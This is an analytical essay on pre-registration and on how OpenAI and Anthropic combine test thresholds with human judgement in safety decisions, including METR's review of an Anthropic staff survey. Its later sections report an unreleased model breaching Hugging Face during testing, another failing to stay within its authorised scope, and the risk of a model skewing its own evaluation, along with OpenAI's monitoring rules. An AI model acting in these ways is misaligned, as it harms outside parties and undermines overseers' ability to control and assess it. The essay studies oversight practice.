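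Zhang had registered that the original tests would count as no worse if they lowered the model's performance on new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points. The measured drop was 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75, so the result met the registered standard.

Zhang then froze a second registration and repeated the experiment with two other models. The registered findings held up, but an exploratory finding, that the original tests did more harm on new tasks with weak tests, did not clearly hold up. Results from one model weakly suggested the opposite, and results from the other showed a similar effect but with too little data to be sure. One paper can't show that registered findings are generally more reliable, but in this case the finding labelled exploratory was the one that warranted caution.

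### What disclosure repairs

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) changed their plans three times after seeing results and listed all three changes in *Predicted Class Correction*. They study image classifiers that return a short list of possible labels. Their method sets a separate threshold for each label, even for labels with no calibration examples. They compared the method with altered versions on five random splits of the data to find out which parts mattered.

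The researchers made several comparisons, so a p-value had to be below 0.0083 to count as significant. One p-value was 0.0094. When they increased the number of splits from five to ten, that result met the threshold.

If researchers test at the 5% level, then double the sample and test again whenever the first result is not significant, their false positive rate rises to about 8%. With a threshold of 0.83%, the same procedure gives a rate of about 1.5%. Disclosing the second test does not lower the error rate, but it lets readers take the extra attempt into account.

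One way is to halve the limit to 0.0042, so that the two attempts together have a risk of at most 0.83%. At ten splits, the smallest effect that Octadion and colleagues mark as significant averages 1.30 times its standard deviation. If they used a paired t-test, this gives

t = 1.30 × √10 = 4.1,

or a p-value of about 0.003. The result therefore seems to survive the stricter limit. Had they reported only the ten splits, nobody would have known that the check was needed.

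The extra splits rearrange the same collection of images, so they reduce only the uncertainty from how the data was divided. With enough splits, even a tiny difference peculiar to this collection would become significant, and neither disclosure nor a stricter limit solves this problem. New images would be stronger evidence than more splits.

Another change is easier to defend. The researchers had calculated a ceiling, the best score any method could reach, but their own method beat it, so their definition of the ceiling had to be wrong. They corrected it and report that the old and new versions agree in 194 of 228 configurations, including the main one.

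### Does registration change results?

The best-known evidence comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, after public registration had begun.

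A researcher who has to name the main outcome beforehand can't later promote whichever outcome improved, so registration should produce a fall if it works. But the study compares two periods, so it can't show how much of the fall came from registration. Ordinary treatment also improved between the two periods, which left new drugs less room to help, and the most effective drugs may have been found first.

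*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the article before the results are known. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

Other explanations are possible here too. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because someone doubted them, and researchers may choose the format for their riskier ideas. The format also guarantees publication, so failed predictions get published. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole arrangement, not the dated plan alone.

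Registration without that guarantee seems to help less. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies usually had larger samples, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro mistakenly cites the paper as evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

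Vague plans may be part of the reason. Bakker and colleagues (2020) examined 106 registrations, half written on a form with detailed questions and half on a less detailed form. The detailed form left researchers less freedom, but neither form removed it all. People reading the same registration agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

Researchers also depart from their plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 registered studies in a leading psychology journal and found only two with no deviations. One study disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. Readers may not notice the deviations, since few peer reviewers seem to consult the registration, based on Hullman's figures.

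A team can avoid some of these problems by registering the program that calculates the gate's verdict along with the written plan. The hypothesis then has to be precise enough to code, and anyone can run the program on the final data to check whether it gives the published verdict. Human judgements still need written rules, and someone still has to compare the registered version with the final one.

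### The case for AI research

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al., 2023) proposes a short registration form for machine learning and reports a qualitative study of how researchers in the field used it. Such a study can show whether people find the form workable and what it makes them think about, but not whether it reduces false claims.

Vaccaro shows how much room for choice there is. People who see a high number before estimating a quantity tend to give higher estimates, an effect called *anchoring*. To test whether language models do this too, Vaccaro combined nine models, three kinds of system prompt, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers:

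9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment.

A score of zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 scores ranged from below zero to above 1. Someone could pick three models from different companies, report that all of them anchor like people, and make a selected result look robust.

This shows what researchers could do but doesn't measure how often they do it. Registering just one of the 2,430 versions still leaves the answer dependent on an arbitrary choice. Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set, with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. For a gate, the worst case may be the better choice if false passes are dangerous.

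*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for interpretability. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods ruled out a direct comparison.

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn them into shared guidelines. They mention registration only in passing, as something an auditor could ask about. Registration probably wouldn't have prevented the contradiction, since each team could have registered its own method and followed it. The two teams needed a common method, or at least a reason to run each other's methods.

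Registration would help more when a single team has many ways to get an answer. In *activation patching*, researchers copy part of a network's activity from one prompt to another and measure how much the output changes. Lan and colleagues note that the ranking of the network's important parts can depend on whether researchers measure the output as probabilities or as the raw scores used to compute them. A team that registers its measure and prompt pairs can't choose the ranking it prefers after seeing the results.

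### Secret pilots and cheap reruns

Pre-registration does not stop a team from trying many analyses in private and registering the one that worked, which is especially easy with AI models. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that registration is of much use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes instead that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because they make hidden searching easier.

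Horton and colleagues have a point, because the low cost of AI experiments weakens pre-registration as well as the experiments themselves. In a study of people, a secret pilot takes time and money, and the registered study then needs new participants. An AI experiment can reuse exactly the same questions. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts that have no real effect, and one of them looks significant at the 5% level by chance. If the team registers that prompt and runs it again on the same model and questions, it will probably get much the same result, and the registration adds nothing. If the team tests the prompt on new questions instead, the chance of another false positive is only 5%.

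The best protection against secret pilots is fresh test data. Vaccaro's template relies on researchers to disclose their pilots, and Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie. A team could also repeat the test with new questions until it succeeds, and publish only that result. An outside organisation can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and running the registered test once.

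Many machine-learning researchers already publish their code. Other people can then check that the final analysis gives the reported numbers, but they can't see the analyses the team abandoned.

### Work that nobody could have planned

Much interpretability research begins when someone looks at a network and notices something odd, and no plan can list such surprises in advance. Octadion and colleagues considered and discarded three explanations for why their method failed on some datasets. They could not have pre-registered their eventual finding that those datasets had too few test examples per label for any method to show an improvement.

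Researchers don't need to pre-register exploratory work, as long as they label it as exploratory. For example, a researcher can read thousands of passages to work out what a feature means and change the description as often as they like. A gate comes later, when someone wants to act on the findings. At that point the researcher fixes the description and tests it on new passages, and that test is easy to plan.

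The label "exploratory" does harm if readers treat every result that carries it as worthless. The sensible response to a surprising exploratory result is to test it again under a registered plan, as Zhang did with two more models.

### Registering a bad threshold

A registration can show that a team chose its threshold early, but not that the threshold is a good one. Chrabot describes 90% and 10% as round numbers, chosen for convention and symmetry. Symmetric thresholds give equal weight to a lost detection and a false one, which would be wrong for anyone who considers a missed ship worse than a false alarm.

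Some faults in a rule chosen in advance appear only once the data arrive. Octadion and colleagues had decided to report results for individual labels only on datasets with a median of at least 30 test examples per label. Their later results suggest that no improvement is detectable below about 35, so the threshold was probably slightly too low. *Prevalence Determines Precision* used a filter for faulty price data that removed any period with a sudden jump. It flagged 86 announcements, and in 68 of them the biggest jump came within five seconds of the announcement, so the filter was deleting the reactions that the researchers wanted to measure. They changed it to examine only prices from before each announcement. Keeping the original filter would have produced a wrong result, however early it had been registered.

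A registration should include the reasons for each threshold, such as how serious false positives and false negatives would be and how often each is expected, so that other people can object before the results are in. In a Registered Report, reviewers comment on the plan while the researchers can still change it. A company can ask someone outside the team to do the same.

The team should also run the whole pipeline on invented data with known answers before registering anything. If the researchers had added artificial price jumps to their data just after some of the announcements, they would have seen the filter delete those jumps.

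## How AI developers combine thresholds and judgement

Pre-registration is easiest when a team knows which number should determine its decision. Developers don't yet have such a number for the most serious decisions about AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy that sets *capability thresholds*, which are written descriptions of the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer has to rely on people to interpret test scores that measure something narrower than those abilities.

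### From words to scores

Anthropic's policy has included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The direct test would be to give a model the job for a few months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes quicker substitutes. In one, the model rewrites machine-learning code to run faster, and a 300-fold speed-up counts as about 40 hours of an expert's work.

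A researcher also has to choose what to work on, cooperate with colleagues and notice when a plan has failed, so a model could reach 300 and still be unable to do the job. But a model that can't do the short tasks almost certainly can't do the job, so Anthropic calls these "rule-out" tests. A low score is supposed to be enough to conclude that the model can't do the job, but after a high score someone has to look for other evidence.

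Even a low score is conclusive only if the testers elicited the model's best performance. With Anthropic's standard setup, Opus 4.6 achieved less than half the speed-up it reached with an experimental *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work).

Rule-out tests also stop being useful when models score highly on them, called *saturation*. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its cyber tests and most of its automated tests of AI research ability.

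Some tests have no clear threshold. SecureBio, an outside group, wrote questions about unusual biological knowledge that might help someone design a new weapon. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of them, and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Anthropic considers the questions a weak proxy and writes that it is unclear what score should count as passing. It did not conclude from these scores that the model was more dangerous than a biologist.

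### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks them because each could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each has two capability thresholds. For cybersecurity, they are roughly as follows:

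| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal | Safeguards during development too, whatever the plans for release |

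Two experts could agree on everything a model did in testing and still disagree about whether the systems it broke into were "many" or "well-defended".

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score fixed beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the capability threshold, or ask for a *deep dive*. A deep dive could be an attempt by human experts to misuse the model, a laboratory study or an evaluation by an outside organisation. The conclusion also reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are.

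An indicative threshold is therefore closer to a trigger for escalation than a gate. A high score leads to more scrutiny, but the group may still decide the model is below the capability threshold. If the score is low, the group may recommend no further action.

This arrangement is therefore less reliable when scores are low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people could get the model to do. A model that scored just below an indicative threshold because of a poor prompt could pass without a deep dive. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. If these include models with low scores, they would work like the random audits of automatic passes described earlier.

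OpenAI's framework does not give figures for its indicative thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has changed them. If publishing the figures would reveal too much about the tests, OpenAI could publish a hash of them instead and prove later that it had kept to them.

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This report defines human review as including the power to change or withhold a verdict, so the leadership is the reviewer and the group is its adviser. The advisers' expertise still matters, and it is somewhat unclear whom they now rely on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

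### GPT-6 Astra

The framework had its first test at the Critical level on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

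The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. This fits the rule of setting thresholds by how much harm each kind of error would do, under which even a small chance of serious danger is enough to hold a model back. OpenAI did not give a probability, so nobody outside the company can say how much doubt is enough.

The announcement also exposed a gap in the framework. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. This was arguably consistent with the rule, since OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical. But a rule that takes effect only on a formal finding gives a developer a reason to delay the finding. The framework partly guards against this by also requiring extra safeguards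 for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI made the finding. In *Path to Astra*, it wrote that the model, if suitably equipped, could discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The framework's phrase is "without human intervention", which is stricter if taken literally. OpenAI may only have meant to state the threshold more plainly, but rewording a threshold that is defined in words can change it without anyone deciding to.

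A Critical rating does not prevent a release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave a second model the same rating on 5 November and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber helped its researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. They also used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. These findings are much closer to what the worded threshold describes than a score on practice problems is, because the flaws are real and other people can check them, but the figures don't show how much of the work the researchers did.

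Human judgement had failed badly a few weeks before the Astra announcement. In July, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

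OpenAI then replaced that judgement with a rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitoring that now covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The investigators send likely breaches of critical security boundaries to staff, who are expected to pause the training or testing if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the training and testing it covers.

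The 30-minute rule has the feature that the Critical finding lacked: it specifies what happens while people are still unsure.

### A withheld model and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's next major decision concerned a model's behaviour more than its abilities. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its 18 November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The capability thresholds of 2025 would not have been enough to make this decision, because they describe what a model can do, not how often it exceeds its instructions.

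The November post divides a model's life into three stages. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, customers do. The model needs a safety review each time before it moves to the next stage. Early on, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it knows little about how the model behaves. As the model gains more access, OpenAI relies more on evidence that the model behaves as intended.

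Reviews at several stages are a clear improvement on a single decision before release, since the Hugging Face breach happened during testing. They also give reviewers more chances to catch a fault, although the reviews may all miss the same faults. The post is less specific than the 2025 framework about who decides. OpenAI writes in the post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the framework the group receives a report on every covered model.

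OpenAI also now uses *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can combine scores and judgement openly, because a critic can see which claim each piece of evidence supports. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" that is hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The same guidelines recommend one conventional gate, in which developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set specific thresholds that block further work.

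OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to revise the text before any of its models became Critical. In August, Constantin reports, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the plan more cautiously, as "looking to evolve" the framework. In late September the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. No later version seems to have appeared by mid-November, so OpenAI apparently rated two models Critical under a text it had said it would update first.

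OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how the company's practices fit emerging legal requirements, including a California law on frontier AI and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. The company wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

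### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached most of the thresholds on the company's automated tests of AI research ability. In one task, it sped up code 427-fold, against a threshold of 300-fold. Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out AI R&D-4, and it announced that it would probably stop using them.

The model stayed below one automated threshold of 22.5, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit of that benchmark found faulty tests in many problems that models often failed, so a score just under 50% may partly reflect flaws in the tests. The result mattered little, however, because it concerned a lower threshold whose requirements Anthropic had already met.

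For AI R&D-4, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked whether three months of improvements to the model's scaffold and tools could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher, with a probability above 50%. Five people gave answers that suggested a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted all five:

| Answer | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
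| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 |
| Likely with three months of improvements | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer to the question | 0 | 1 |

There was good reason to ask, because several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its system card gives the result as 0 of 16.

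But Anthropic did not report any similar follow-up with the other 11, so the scrutiny was one-sided. Some might have had a harder threshold in mind. If a quarter of the 11 had changed their answers when asked, the final count would have been about three instead of zero.

Anthropic had not set in advance how many positive answers would mean that the model had reached the threshold. It wrote that it would expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its research areas. Five out of 16 is 31%, which may or may not count as many. Since 11 people had said no from the start, Anthropic might well have reached the same verdict without the follow-up, but nobody can check because there was no rule to apply to the first answers.

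The staff also said that the model struggled to revise plans when it learned something new, lost track of large codebases and missed simple solutions. These specific observations are about the job itself, so in some ways they are better evidence than the count. Respondents estimated that the model increased their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which suggests that they either did very different work or estimated very differently.

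Anthropic acknowledged that the case for ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold was weaker for Opus 4.6 than for any earlier model. A model that reaches the threshold must have a certain level of security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.6 already had the required security, and Anthropic published a report of this kind even though it had ruled out the threshold. Anthropic had therefore already done much of what would be required if the survey result was wrong.

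The system card also discloses that Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the tests and analyse the results. They found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals, but a model with such goals could interfere with its own assessment.

Anthropic had also changed a threshold in a biology test. Experts with PhDs used the model to help them write step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of 18. Fewer failures indicate a more dangerous model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had set an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to be more capable to meet it.

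The groups using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both the old and new thresholds, so the change did not affect this verdict. Anthropic disclosed the old threshold and said that 1.8 better represents the obstacles people face in a real laboratory. But it made the change after seeing results from earlier models, and Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, not far above the old threshold. A later model that averages 3 failures won't trigger the warning, although it would have under the old threshold.

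### METR's verdict on the survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low. METR reviewed the argument for this conclusion that spring, with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate to establish it.

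The most damaging criticism is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 had put the probability at 30%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. A developer therefore can't use this question to rule out a danger at the 1% level. METR recommends adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

METR also doubts that staff can estimate these things accurately. In its randomised trials of AI tools, developers gave unreliable estimates of how AI affected their work. METR is especially sceptical when people who have spent little time using a model guess what it could do with better tools.

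METR considered the wording of the survey and the selective follow-up to be smaller problems. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Both could make people more likely to give the answer that let the release go ahead. Employees might also feel more pressure in a follow-up conversation than on a form, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

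METR also classed the sample size as a minor issue. Even if none of the 16 people surveyed truly held the opposite view, up to 17% of all staff could hold it, based on a one-sided 95% bound that assumes a random sample. A larger survey would narrow this range but would not fix the problem with the 50% option.

One reporting error was Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had judged that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR treated the claim as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR (2026) recommends the original review to readers because it covers the report as METR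 received it.

Another objection, separate from the survey's flaws, is that it asked only about replacing a whole researcher. AI could carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then speed up enormously without full automation, and bring many of the same dangers.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. Opus 4.6 had also been public for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable evidence about the model. The months of public use can show that Anthropic's decision to release it turned out well, but they came too late to be a reason for that decision.

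The review was not fully independent, because a confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to remove sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. A veto matters less once a critical review has been published, but readers wouldn't know if a review had been blocked.

### Anthropic's later models

Anthropic's later system cards put less weight on automated tests of research ability and more on comparisons with other models. According to Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was comparable in ability to Claude Mythos 5. It added that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers and had not dramatically accelerated the company's work.

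Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) similarly argues that the model is "at or slightly above" Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research, remains far from replacing staff, and has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development that Anthropic can attribute to AI. Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with this.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is efficient when the earlier model was thoroughly assessed. But with any relative threshold, a series of models that are each "slightly above" the last can end up far above the first. Anthropic had feared, on the biology questions, that gradual change could hide the crossing of an important threshold. Comparing models with its own research staff guards against this, because the staff's job doesn't become easier as models improve.

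Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. A doubling of the pace of development is quantitative but not simple to measure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data and interviewed staff, and found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

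This doesn't contradict the system card, because AI may be responsible for only part of the increase. Suppose more staff and computing power would have made the work 1.4 times as fast anyway. AI then sped up the work by 2/1.4, or about 1.43 times, over the year, well short of a doubling. If AI had already made the work 1.5 times as fast by the start of that year, its total speedup is 1.5 × 1.43, or about 2.1 times. The verdict can therefore depend on the choice of baseline year and on an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and people have to judge both.

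Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. The company redacted much of what METR had seen, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate, so outsiders can't redo the attribution. Anthropic has since released newer models, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to 9 November.

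### The dispute over discretion

Critics object that policies of this kind leave developers free to reach whatever verdict they like. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman praised the new version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But Stein-Perlman did not consider the framework much of a commitment, because it does not state how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

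The same complaint applies to capability thresholds. A developer that never states which result would change its mind can't be caught breaking its rule. This makes it harder for outsiders to decide how much to believe a reassuring verdict. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and that the developer would correctly clear a safe model 95% of the time. If it would also clear a dangerous model 5% of the time, a verdict that the model is safe lowers their estimate from 10% to 0.6%. If pressure to release would lead it to clear a dangerous model 60% of the time, the same verdict lowers their estimate only to 6.6%. Outsiders see the same published verdict in both cases, and a rule stated in advance would help them tell which kind of developer they are dealing with.

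The case of Opus 4.6 gives this argument some support. The model reached most of Anthropic's thresholds for automated tests, and the company then turned to a survey for which it had no threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, described the result as a reliance on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He thought the decision to release the model was correct but that the system behind it had broken down. In the second part of the commentary, he wrote that the process was not on track to give reliable answers about Opus 5.

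Developers can reply that a fixed threshold on test scores would have been worse. The automated tests were designed so that low scores would rule out danger, and nobody had shown that a high score meant a model could do a researcher's job. Under a fixed threshold, Opus 4.6 would have counted as reaching AI R&D-4. METR, a critic with access to unpublished evidence, thinks that would have been wrong. A fixed threshold would also encourage developers to choose tests that their models are unlikely to pass.

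Discretion can also make a developer more cautious. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra while its evaluation was still incomplete, and Anthropic wrote its extra report on Opus 4.6 although it had not concluded that it had to. In both cases, a company bound only by scores could have waited for a clear result. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz considered every other developer's system worse than Anthropic's.

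The developers are right that present tests are too weak to be the sole basis for decisions, but the judgement they use should still follow rules. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets conditions on one use of discretion. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it publicly admits the change, remains more protective than the other developer, and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. People still have to judge whether the conditions hold, but outsiders can at least see whether OpenAI made the admission.

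Anthropic could have treated its survey in the same way. Before sending it out, the company could have fixed the wording, asked for percentages, and committed to questioning a random selection of respondents instead of only those with alarming answers. It could also have committed to treating the threshold as reached if, say, four of the 16 respondents gave a probability above 10%, unless it published its reasons for overruling them. Staff who knew this rule might answer with the release in mind, and METR feared that the survey's opening lines would have the same effect. Anthropic could avoid this by giving the rule to an outside organisation beforehand and telling respondents about it only after they had answered.
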